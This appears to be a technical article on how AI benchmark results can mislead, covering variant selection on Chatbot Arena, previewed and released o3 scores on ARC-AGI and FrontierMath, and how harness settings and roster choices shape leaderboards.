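The last entry is close to the Arena's own estimate of 11 points, from a simulation based on real votes. An excess of 17 points would raise the expected win rate against an equal opponent only from 50% to 52.4%, but it can still affect a model's rank. Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which were rated 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The Arena was right that a gap of this size is ordinary noise, since each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a company benefits from that noise if it can publish the higher of two such ratings.

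Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Even a 50-point gain would require the measured ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, well above the 11 points expected from noise after 1,000 votes. The rest of the spread would have to come from real differences between the variants.

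*Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena's technical response, objects that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with noise, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. If the standard deviation is 27 points in total and 11 from noise, about 42 of the 50 points are a real improvement with Arena voters and about 8 are luck. This is a strong answer to the charge that the scores are wrong, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fairness, because a competitor that submits one model can't make the same selection. The variant that voters prefer may also not be the best by other measures.

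Luck is unlikely to explain the 30-place gap between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick. Choosing the highest scorer among 27 equally good variants would add about 22 points to the score if each variant had received 1,000 votes. Zuckerberg also attributed the high rank to tuning.

### When fresh votes remove the bias

The bias from selection disappears if the Arena calculates the final rating only from votes cast after the company has chosen its variant. The errors in those votes are unrelated to the choice, so they average zero. If the Arena pools the old votes with the new ones, the bias fades gradually. With ten equally good variants and 2,000 votes each, the chosen variant's rating is expected to start 12 points too high. The excess falls to 6 points after 2,000 new votes and to about 1 after 18,000.

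Before the dispute, the Arena published a model's rating once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A new model's first public score could therefore be based entirely on the votes its developer had used to choose it. In its reply, the Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the chosen model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

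New votes cannot remove the effect of tuning a model to voters' tastes, since new voters will mostly share those tastes. The votes also have to be cast on the released model. Another 10,000 votes on the experimental Maverick would have made its score more precise, but would not have measured the quality of the downloadable version.

### Present rules for unreleased models

Under the current rules, a company can still test several variants at once under anonymous labels, within the site's capacity. The Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant, unless the company withdraws it first, then gives the company the result privately and removes the variant. If the company releases a variant it has tested, the Arena marks the score as preliminary until the variant receives enough fresh votes. This now applies however many variants the company tested, but the rules don't specify how many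 votes are enough.

A company can also have a score listed before full release if it makes the model available for direct chat on the Arena. It must confirm that the tested and released models are identical, publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks of the score, and keep it accessible for at least 30 days. Once the Arena begins testing a publicly released model, the company can't stop the test or hold back the score.

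Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to publish the score of every variant, including withdrawn ones, and to limit each company to a fixed number of variants at a time, for example three. The Arena has adopted neither proposal, but in June 2025 it began a public list of the models it had removed from battles.

The Arena can check the written confirmation of identity most easily for open-weight models, because it can run the released files itself, as it did with Maverick. For a closed model, it can only compare the public API's answers with those from the earlier test. Even with identical weights, the system prompt may differ. The April 2026 rules let a company choose the system prompt for its public model on the Arena, but the current rules no longer include this provision. To reproduce an Arena result from that period, an evaluator would need the system prompt as well as the model identifier.

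## o3 and later models on ARC-AGI

OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, but the model it released under that name in April 2025 was different and scored much lower on two prominent benchmarks. As with Meta's experimental Maverick, readers could never test the model whose scores they had seen. The o3 case is better documented because the nonprofit ARC Prize tested both versions on the same questions.

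ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test whether a system can solve unfamiliar puzzles. Each task in ARC-AGI-1, the first version, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize tests hosted models on 100 "semi-private" tasks, which it has not published but has to send to the vendors' APIs.

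### Two models named o3

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) covers the December tests, for which OpenAI chose two levels of compute. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) covers the released model.

| Version | Setting | Score on the 100 tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% | $4,560 |
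| April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% | Not published |
| April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% | Not published |
| April 2025 | High reasoning effort | Too few replies to score | Not published |

The larger December run used about 172 times as much compute as the smaller one and scored 11.8 points higher. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. It reported costs for the released model only on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, where o3 scored below 3% and cost $1.22 per task at low effort and $2.52 at medium. These costs suggest that the released model was much cheaper to run, but they come from a different test.

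Chance is unlikely to explain the lower scores. If the two scores are treated as independent, the gap between 75.7% and 53% has a standard error of about 6.6 points, so the gap is more than three standard errors. Missing replies don't explain the gap either. At medium effort o3 answered 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong, but getting all seven right would have raised its score only to 60%.

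At high effort, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, or about 30. Its score on all 100 could have been anything from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize warned against using the 82% because answers that came back sooner were more often correct and the unanswered tasks tended to be harder. An evaluator who left out the failed requests would have published a score in the same range as December's and might have concluded that nothing had changed.

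OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December version. Unlike that version, it could process images, and it had less compute available for each answer. OpenAI had also fine-tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks but had not trained the released one directly on the benchmark. The training tasks are separate from the 100 test tasks. Practice with the format may still have helped, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without it.

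Since all of this changed at once, it's impossible to tell from the scores how much each difference mattered. Compute clearly helped the December model, which ARC Prize now calls "o3-preview", but even its lower-compute run scored far higher than the released model at medium effort. To separate the causes, an evaluator would have to run the December model with the released model's compute, but OpenAI never offered the December model to the public. OpenAI will shut down the released snapshot on 11 December 2026, after which outsiders won't be able to test either version through its API.

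### The FrontierMath gap

OpenAI also announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved 25.2% of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, when other models solved under 2%. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal scaffold, more compute or different questions. OpenAI's figure may have come from the 180 problems in the November 2024 version of the benchmark, while Epoch AI used 290 problems from the February 2025 version.

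The change of questions can explain only part of the gap. The released model's score of 10% on the newer set of 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if that set contained all 180 of the older problems, and all 29 correct answers fell among them, the model would have scored 16% on the older set, 9 points below OpenAI's figure. Noise cannot plausibly explain the full 15-point gap, which has a standard error of about 3.7 points.

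The model, the compute and the scaffold could still explain the difference. When OpenAI announced the result, its research chief Mark Chen said it was obtained with "aggressive test-time compute settings". The company's chart also showed a lower figure, close to the 10% that Epoch AI later measured. If that figure came from the same model with less compute, compute could account for most of the difference on FrontierMath. On ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, the December model was well ahead even in its lower-compute run.

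The name "FrontierMath" has since come to refer to more than one set of problems. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of harder problems that Epoch AI added in 2025. Neither o3 score includes that set.

### What the adapted setup changes

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with turn-based games that have no instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs on each level compared with the median for people who completed that level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

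In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to the model's memory. The test software discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages.

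OpenAI reran the games through its Responses API with two settings from its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. *Compaction* summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI also measured the length limit in tokens instead of characters. It considered this a minor difference because nearly all the text was game grids, which its software converts at one token per character.

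ARC Prize added a similar setup, the Provider Adapter, when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Its testing policy distinguishes the two in this way:

| | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The same minimal one for every vendor | The vendor's own features for managing context |
| Carried from one request to the next | Notes the model chooses to keep | The model's reasoning, in a form ARC Prize can't read |
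| Long conversations | Model must rely on the notes and history it still has | Compaction |
| Code execution and web search | Off by default | Off by default |

The adapter therefore gives the model a better memory without changing the games or adding a code tool. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much this matters on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gain (points) | Standard cost (thousands of dollars) | Adapter cost (thousands of dollars) |
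|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

On the standard setup, scores varied widely with reasoning effort, and the model did worse at low effort than with none. With the adapter, it scored above 96% at every level. The best-known comparison is between 62.7% on the standard setup at maximum effort and 99.9% with the adapter at high effort. When both setups used the same effort level, the gain from the adapter ranged from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. The adapter also made every run cheaper. On games that the model solved in both setups, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

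OpenAI's launch announcement cited the 99.9% score as evidence that GPT-6 Astra had saturated the benchmark. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's own software. On this standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7%. With adapted settings, it rose from 38.3% to 99.9%, although the 38.3% comes from the public games. Progress since July was large on either basis, but comparing 7.8% with 99.9% exaggerates it because the two scores come from different setups.

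### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

In November 2026, the choice of setup reversed the order of two leading models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed the provider adapter to reach 100% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). On the standard setup, ARC Prize gave it 70.3%, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's review of Claude Fable 5.2 lists a standard score of 79%, so that model's 97.7% presumably also came from an adapter.

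| Setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.3% | 79% | Claude, by about 9 points |
| Provider Adapter | 100% | 97.7% | GPT, by 2.3 points |

Mixing the setups would produce much larger gaps, even if every score were reported correctly. A table with GPT's adapter score and Claude's standard score would put GPT 21 points ahead, while one with GPT's standard score and Claude's adapter score would put Claude 27 points ahead.

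The evidence that either model is better on either setup is weak. ARC Prize runs each test only once. When it tested Claude Opus 4.8 earlier in the year, the semi-private set had 55 games. If it still does, and each game counts equally, the usual formula gives an upper limit on the standard error, because games can earn partial credit. That limit is about 8 points for the gap on the standard setup, nearly as large as the gap, and about 2 points for the gap with the adapter. A game-by-game comparison might show that the differences are more reliable.

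The effect of the setup is much clearer. GPT-6.2 Astra gained about 30 points from the adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 gained about 19.

### Common or adapted conditions

ARC Prize argues that the standard setup allows a fair comparison between vendors. Every model gets the same minimal interface and all the information it needs to solve each game, and must choose what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions. A common setup also prevents a vendor's engineering around the model from counting as the model's own ability.

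OpenAI replies that a benchmark always measures settings along with the model, and that the official settings did not match how people use its models. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex. OpenAI therefore recommends relying on tests with retained reasoning and compaction to compare models. Both are features of its own API, so it has a commercial interest in that advice, but the large gain from using them supports its account of the problem.

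A common interface is fair only if it handicaps every model about equally. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of API without features that Claude's API already had. If it had, some of the gap between the vendors came from the interface. GPT-6.2 Astra's larger gain from the adapter would fit that explanation, but it would also fit if Claude is better at keeping useful notes.

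ARC Prize tries to give humans and models the same test, and human players remember the reasoning behind their last move, which is an argument for giving models some form of memory. That argument has limits, since ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. In another experiment, with a setup called PRO-LONG, GPT-6 Astra could run its own programs. It built a maze solver for one game, then added code to model combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

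Adapted setups also make results harder to repeat. The adapter score depends partly on the vendor's compaction software, so an update to that software could change the score even if the model stays the same. An evaluator who adapts the setup for one vendor also has to make a comparable effort for the others. The Decoder's headline compared GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's settings with Claude Opus 5, whose official score of 30.2% came from ARC Prize's own test.

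The adapter score is more relevant to a company that will use a model through its vendor's API. The standard score better measures how well models cope when they must manage their own notes, though neither score measures the model alone. Since GPT-6 Astra's release, ARC Prize has committed to reporting both scores, clearly labelled.

### Effort, cost and setup in a results row

ARC Prize's summary of results lists GPT-5.6's standard score of 7.78% and GPT-6's adapter score of 99.95% in the same ARC-AGI-3 column. The row for Claude Opus 5 also mixes levels of reasoning effort. Its 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 came from maximum effort, but its 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 came from high effort, the only level ARC Prize had time to test, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The model identifier alone would not reveal either difference.

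A run's cost shows how much computation a score required only if readers know the prices used to calculate it. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a cost of $6,677 for the December o3's cheaper run on 400 public tasks. ARC Prize later raised the figure for the same run to $66,772 by using the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro. In December 2025 it adopted a rate of $80 per million tokens, at which the run's 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900, but its table still shows $66,772.

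These revisions also affect which results qualify for a leaderboard. The o3 run that scored 75.7% met ARC Prize's $10,000 limit and costs $2,680 at the current rate, but it would have cost about $20,100 at the o1-pro price. ARC Prize's policy still limits each run to $10,000, yet all twelve published runs of GPT-6 Astra cost more. A reader comparing two models needs to know whether the evaluator applied the same budget to both, because a limit that stops one model early can lower its score.

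The name of a setup may not be enough to identify it. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* records a change to the default prompt that explicitly invited models to carry information forward. This could affect the notes a model keeps in the standard setup, so "standard" scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. Reports should therefore give the version of the test software with the score.

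ARC Prize's public configuration files provide much of this information. As ARC Prize's *arc-agi-benchmarking* explains, each file for its older benchmarks specifies the exact identifier, the provider, the token limit, the temperature and the prices with their date. The name of the configuration usually includes the reasoning effort. For GPT-6 Astra's best result on ARC-AGI-3, a usable row would read:

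| Identifier | Effort | Setup | Questions | Runs | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | High | Provider Adapter, with software version | Semi-private games | 1 | 99.9% | $18,817, with date of prices |

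## How evaluators choose which models to test

A results table can mislead readers through its choice of models, even if its record for each model is complete. The evaluators Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI, and Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) choose models in different ways.

### Three rosters

Artificial Analysis tests closed and open-weight models itself and combines nine benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns a quarter of the total weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

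Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects scores from other sources. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) traced the sources of 4,605 scores in Epoch AI's collection. Epoch AI had produced 23% of them, other evaluators 34%, and the models' developers 26%. The remaining 17% had no identifiable source.

Percy Liang and colleagues designed HELM to give every model the same tests. Their first paper, published in 2022, covered 30 models. Until then, the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core tests, and the team raised this to 96%. The team included some closed models that the public could not use, but left out others, such as Google's PaLM, because it had no access to them.

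| | Artificial Analysis | Epoch AI | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of scores | Its own tests | Its own tests, other evaluators and developers | Its own tests |
| Open-weight models | One score per model, with prices and speeds for each host | Tries hosts until one reproduces a known score | Names the host in the model's configuration |
| Reasoning effort | In the row's name, as in "Claude Opus 5.5 (max)" | Separate scores for different levels | Separate rows, as for Claude 4 Opus with and without extended thinking |
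| Preview models | Included | Included, with an entry for each version | Included, with the date in the name |
| Combined score | Weighted average of nine benchmarks | A scale fitted to whichever tests each model took | Average win rate at first, later average score |
| Changes | Numbered versions of the index | Recalculated as new scores arrive | Numbered releases, with old ones kept online |

The three approaches differ most for retired models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, so nobody could run it through Anthropic's API on the new benchmarks that Artificial Analysis added to its index that October. Epoch AI can still place the model on its scale using old scores. HELM's old releases preserve comparisons between models of the same period, but they can't show how a retired model would compare with a new one on a new test.

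Like Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis tries to keep failed requests out of its published scores. It retries a failed request up to 30 times, reviews the remaining failures by hand and withholds results affected by persistent faults. It makes an exception when every available API for a closed model blocks a question. These blocked questions can lower the model's score, though the company considers the effect immaterial.

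### When the index changes

Artificial Analysis used nine versions of its index between January and November 2026. The top score fell from 73 to 50 when the company introduced version 4.0, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with 63 in August, and Gemini 4 Carbon led version 5 with 59 in October. A chart that joined these scores would make the best models appear to get worse, although the company had only made the tests harder.

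While version 4.0 was in use, Artificial Analysis replaced two of its graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, after Google deprecated them. In August it replaced three more with GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) moved all its published scores to the new version. Most scores changed by less than a point, but one changed by 2.7 points, even though the models being tested were the same.

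Evaluators can sometimes correct grading errors without running a test again. In September the company found that SciCode, a scientific programming test, had been failing slow but correct programs. It raised the time limit from 60 to 300 seconds and regraded the results. In November it regraded every model on the physics test CritPt. Evaluators can also regrade retired models if they have saved the replies, but a fault in the serving stack requires new replies.

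The company handles AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, differently. It rates models partly through paired comparisons, so a new model could change every older rating, as on Chatbot Arena. To prevent this, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index. The rating then counts as

AA-Briefcase score = (Elo − 500) / 2,000, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

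Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 1609 converts to 0.55, which at a 15% weight adds about 8.3 points to its index. Freezing ratings keeps old scores steady, but an early rating may then reflect weaker opponents than a later one.

Anyone who saves these scores also needs the exact version of the index. The sample response in Artificial Analysis' *The model intelligence API* records the version as "5", which does not distinguish 5.0 from 5.0.1, the version with the new CritPt grades.

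### Gemini 4 Carbon

On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google's model first on an index launched the day before. Only selected users could try Carbon at the time. Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, reports that these users included cybersecurity defenders in a restricted programme called Fairwind, and that Google opened the model to paying API customers on 10 November.

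LeMagIT's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that Carbon led by about one point. That lead is too small to establish that it was the best model. Apart from AA-Briefcase, the tests in the index have between 40 and 3,000 questions. If each test's standard error takes its largest possible value, √(0.25/n), where n is the number of questions, the weighted total has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

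Restricted models are worth testing because a government or a safety researcher may want to know what the most capable models can do before the public gets them. Without Carbon, the results would have been 13 days behind the state of the technology, and for models that stay restricted the lag could be much longer. HELM's inclusion of closed models in 2022 served a similar purpose.

On 28 October, Carbon's first place had little value for someone choosing a model, and outsiders could not repeat the test. LeMagIT pointed out that restricted access made it hard to judge Carbon's performance in cybersecurity, which Google had emphasised. The released model might also have differed from the tested one, as happened with Meta's private variant of Maverick. By the time Carbon became public, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was on sale. Eight days later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial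 Analysis (2026) scored slightly higher than Carbon. A list of public models might therefore never have shown Carbon in first place.

One table can serve both groups of readers if it has an access column and a second ranking of only generally available models. When Claude Fable 5 led its index in June but was unavailable, Artificial Analysis (2026) similarly named the best available model separately. The access column should include dates, because Carbon was restricted for less than two weeks. It should also specify the version, since Google still offers a separate cybersecurity version of Carbon, with fewer guardrails, only to selected users. That version might answer questions that the public one refuses.

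Google also launched Carbon at a temporary price, half the standard rate, with no confirmed end date. Artificial Analysis calculated that Carbon cost $7.76 per index task at the standard rate, compared with $6.25 for GPT-6 Astra and $10.04 for Claude Opus 5.5. At half price, Carbon would have cost about $3.88, less than either, so evaluators need to state which price they use when comparing costs.

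### Matching names across sources

No single source has every score, price and release date, so researchers often combine several and have to decide which names refer to the same model. For example, Zhu's price index, which tracks what AI services charge after adjusting for model quality, draws on 21,024 prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, and on benchmark data for 782 models. Zhu could match prices to scores for only 500 models, or 64% of the scored models and 16% of the priced ones.

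Prices were available for 203 models in both July and August 2026, and 72% of these models had exactly the same price in both months. But Zhu's label for each endpoint included the source of its price, which was an archived web page for every month up to July and a live one for August. The same endpoint therefore got a new label in August, so 286 of July's 295 endpoints seemed to have disappeared and 233 of August's 242 seemed to be new.

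The first version of the paper included August and reported an annual quality-adjusted price decline of 0.73 in logarithms, or about 52%. The revised version ends in July and reports a decline of 0.51, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu made this correction after seeing the August result, overriding a rule set in advance, and reports results for both periods.

In this case the labels make one model look like two. Evaluators can easily make the opposite mistake, treating two models as one, if they remove dates and settings from names. Willison (2026) mentions "DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (max)", a name from Artificial Analysis, and DeepSeek's repository "DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731". Removing the four-digit dates would make each of these look the same as any earlier release of that model. Removing "(max)" would combine scores from different levels of reasoning effort.

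Matching model names exactly can still produce errors. Artificial Analysis uses "claude-opus-5-5" as its short label for the row "Claude Opus 5.5 (max)", while Anthropic uses the same string as a model identifier that does not fix the effort level. A researcher who joined data from the two sources on that string could attach the maximum-effort score to a test run at a lower effort level.

A careful match therefore keeps the original name from each source and adds a shared key for the developer, snapshot, host and effort level. Zhu also manually checked the 20 largest price disagreements between sources. Most came from resellers that set their own prices, and five came from old listings of models no longer on sale. This kind of check takes little effort and catches the errors most likely to change a result.

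### One scale for models that took different tests

The models in a large collection have rarely all taken the same tests. A plain average favours those that took easy ones. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index instead estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. Zhu uses a closely related model, which is written out in the paper as

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a(θ − d) + error,

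where s is a model's score on a benchmark as a proportion, θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The left side stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further gains are harder to see.

Suppose four models have taken some combination of GPQA Diamond and a harder test:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Harder test | Plain average | Capability θ |
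|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 65% | 1.39 |
| B | 60% | 27% | 44% | 0.41 |
| C | Not taken | 70% | 70% | 2.23 |
| D | 75% | Not taken | 75% | 1.10 |

The scale needs a fixed point, so Zhu sets a = 1 and d = 0 for GPQA Diamond. Model A's capability is then ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and B's is 0.41. A and B also took the harder test, so their scores place it on the same scale. A scored 50%, which puts the test's difficulty at 1.39, and the gap between A's and B's scores gives a = 1 for this test also. Model C scored 70% on it, which puts C's capability 0.85 above the test's difficulty, at 2.23. C's expected score on GPQA Diamond is therefore about 90%. The fitted scale ranks C first and D third, although D has the highest plain average.

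Real scores never fit this exactly, so software finds the values that fit best. Zhu first fits ten benchmarks with scores for both older and newer models, then places everything else relative to them. Epoch AI's method fixes the scale with a single benchmark. The two sets of capability estimates have a correlation of 0.93 across 504 models. This agreement is reassuring but partly expected, because both methods use the same collection of scores.

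The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. On chess puzzles, a question-by-question measure of skill had almost no correlation (0.10) with Zhu's overall estimate, though that measure covered only 20 models. The result also depends on the tests that link the other tests. If a faulty host lowered A's and B's scores on the harder test, the software would overestimate that test's difficulty and place C too high.

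Training on the test questions may also distort results. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine linking benchmarks that could be checked. Removing all six barely changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but it roughly halved the estimated price of an extra unit of capability, from 1.00 to 0.48 on Zhu's scale, treating the capability estimates as exact. The order of models on such an index is therefore more reliable than the distances between them. For example, the five-point gap between the May and June 2025 previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index depends more on the choice of benchmarks than their order does.

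### How the spread of a roster affects its conclusions

Two evaluators can use the same benchmark with the same accuracy and reach different conclusions because one of them tested a wider range of models. Statisticians measure this with the reliability of the scores, the share of their variance that comes from real differences between models. If the true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the measurement error has a standard deviation of s,

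reliability = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Suppose the error is 4 points. A roster that runs from small, cheap models to the leading ones might have true scores with a standard deviation of 15 points. A roster of leading models might have a standard deviation of 3. If true scores and errors are normally distributed, the two rosters compare as follows:

| | Wide roster (τ = 15) | Narrow roster (τ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
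| Reliability | 225/241 = 0.93 | 9/25 = 0.36 |
| Expected true lead of a model that scores 6 points above average | 5.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Chance that the scores put a random pair in the right order | 92% | 70% |
| Measured correlation with something whose true correlation is 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The last row matters for studies of whether benchmark scores predict something else, such as sales or user satisfaction. Researchers who test six leading models might find a weak relationship and conclude that the benchmark is useless, while researchers who test forty varied models find a strong one, even though the underlying relationship could be the same. With the narrow roster, an evaluator would need about 25 times as many questions to reduce the error to 0.8 points and reach a reliability of 0.93.

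Zhu uses the same ratio to correct uncertain capability estimates, moving each one toward the average of comparable models and moving the least certain ones furthest. The typical model has a standard error of 0.135, which gives a reliability of 0.94 when the comparison group is models that entered the data in the same month and 0.98 when it is all models. The most uncertain model has a standard error of 3.337 and a reliability of 0.02, so its corrected estimate is almost entirely the group average.

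Leading models usually have more precise capability estimates because evaluators test them more. The median standard error falls from 0.187 in the lowest fifth of models by capability to 0.084 in the highest. This precision partly offsets the problem of a narrow roster, although leading models also tend to be closer together in capability.

### Dates, families and missing models

Evaluators often compare models of different ages. A comparison of one vendor's September model with another's November model partly measures two months of general progress. The release date can also be ambiguous. Carbon has one date for its restricted launch and another for its public release, and a dataset may list a third. Zhu's data first include prices for GPT-5 nano in September 2025, although OpenAI released the GPT-5 models on 7 August. That model accounted for 43% of September's fall in the price index,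 so the largest monthly fall in the series appears a month late.

Including several rows from one model family can change the ranking of other models. HELM originally ranked models by their average win rate, the share of other models that each one beat on a test, averaged over the tests. Suppose model A beats model B on the first of two tests and loses to it on the second, so each has a win rate of 50%. The evaluator then adds model C at three levels of reasoning effort, and all three rows score between A and B on the first test and below both on the second. A now beats all four other rows on the first test and three on the second, which raises its win rate to 87.5%. B beats none on the first and all four on the second, so its win rate stays at 50%. The ranking has changed even though A and B gave the same answers as before. Ranking by average score avoids this particular problem.

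Repeated rows also give a family too much influence over averages and trends. If a model appears at k levels of effort, Zhu gives each row a weight of 1/k, so the model counts once. Counting each host's offering separately can cause the same problem. In the OECD's *AIKoD data*, average quality covers all offerings, even if several providers offer the same model. Suppose a model with a quality of 50 has twelve hosts and a model with a quality of 60 has one. Average quality is then 50.8 across the offerings on the market, but 55 across the models developers have built.

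The models missing from a roster are rarely a random selection. At $10.04 a task, 500 tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $5,000. An evaluator who drops models above a certain cost will often lose the strongest ones, which narrows the spread of the remaining scores and makes them less reliable. Evaluators may also leave out free models. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) excluded experimental models with no listed price from its comparison of accuracy and cost. This was reasonable, since they had no price to plot, but one of them may have been the best value available that month.

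Hosts charge different prices for the same open-weight model, so the price in a table may not come from the host that produced the score. For cost figures, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* allows either the developer's rate or the median across all hosts. A host charging the median price may use a lower output limit or a faulty parser, so the company's separate Endpoint Accuracy Index is useful alongside the price.

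### A roster for December 2026

Suppose a company wants to know whether October's ranking holds for its own office work, now that Carbon is public. It has 500 tasks with known correct results and plans to test on 7 and 8 December 2026. It chooses Carbon, the two closed models that Artificial Analysis compared it with in October, and an open-weight model that the company could run itself:

| Field | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 |
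|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GLM-5.3 Flash |
| Reason for including it | First in October | Ahead of Carbon as a coding agent in October | OpenAI's leading model in October | Public weights and a fully documented setup |
| Identifier | gemini-4-carbon | claude-opus-5-5 | gpt-6-astra | zai-org/GLM-5.3-Flash, revision 46a050b |
| Access | Restricted from 28 October, public from 10 November | Public | Public | Downloadable weights |
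| Host and interface | Google, Gemini API | Anthropic's API | OpenAI, Responses API | Company's own servers, SGLang 0.5.21, FP8 |
| Reasoning effort | High | Max | Max | Highest available, written out |
| Temperature | Default, since Google has deprecated the setting | No setting in the API version of 21 October | No custom value allowed | Developer's recommended value |
| Version check | modelVersion in each response | Model name in each response | Model name in each response | Hash of the downloaded files and software |
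| Price per million tokens, input and output | $4 and $20, with any discount listed separately | $4 and $20 | $10 and $50 | Hardware rental divided by tokens used |

The roster omits Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon because the company is checking October's result. A company deciding in December which model to buy should include them. Writing down the selection rule before the test prevents the company from adding or dropping models after seeing their scores.

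The developers' own services are the best choice for the three closed models because they avoid differences introduced by a cloud partner. The company runs GLM itself because other hosts serve the model with varying accuracy. The effort levels for the closed models match those in Artificial Analysis's October comparison. "High" and "max" are the vendors' own labels and do not mean equal amounts of computation, so the results should also include the number of tokens used.

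The remaining fields apply to all four rows:

| Field | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test period | 7 and 8 December, with the time of every request in UTC | A short period makes a change of version less likely, and the times help to locate one |
| Order | Tasks in random order, with all four models running in parallel | An outage or update then affects a mixture of tasks |
| Test setup | One scaffold, with its version, prompts and tools | Differences between scaffolds should not count as differences between models |
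| Output limit | The highest each model allows | A shared low limit would penalise models that reason at length |
| Failed requests | Up to 30 attempts, then a manual review and a published count | The readers can separate outages from wrong answers |
| Grader | A program where possible, otherwise a saved open-weight model from outside the roster | The company can regrade later, and no model judges its own family |
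| Retirement | Any announced date for each identifier | It sets the deadline for repeating the test |
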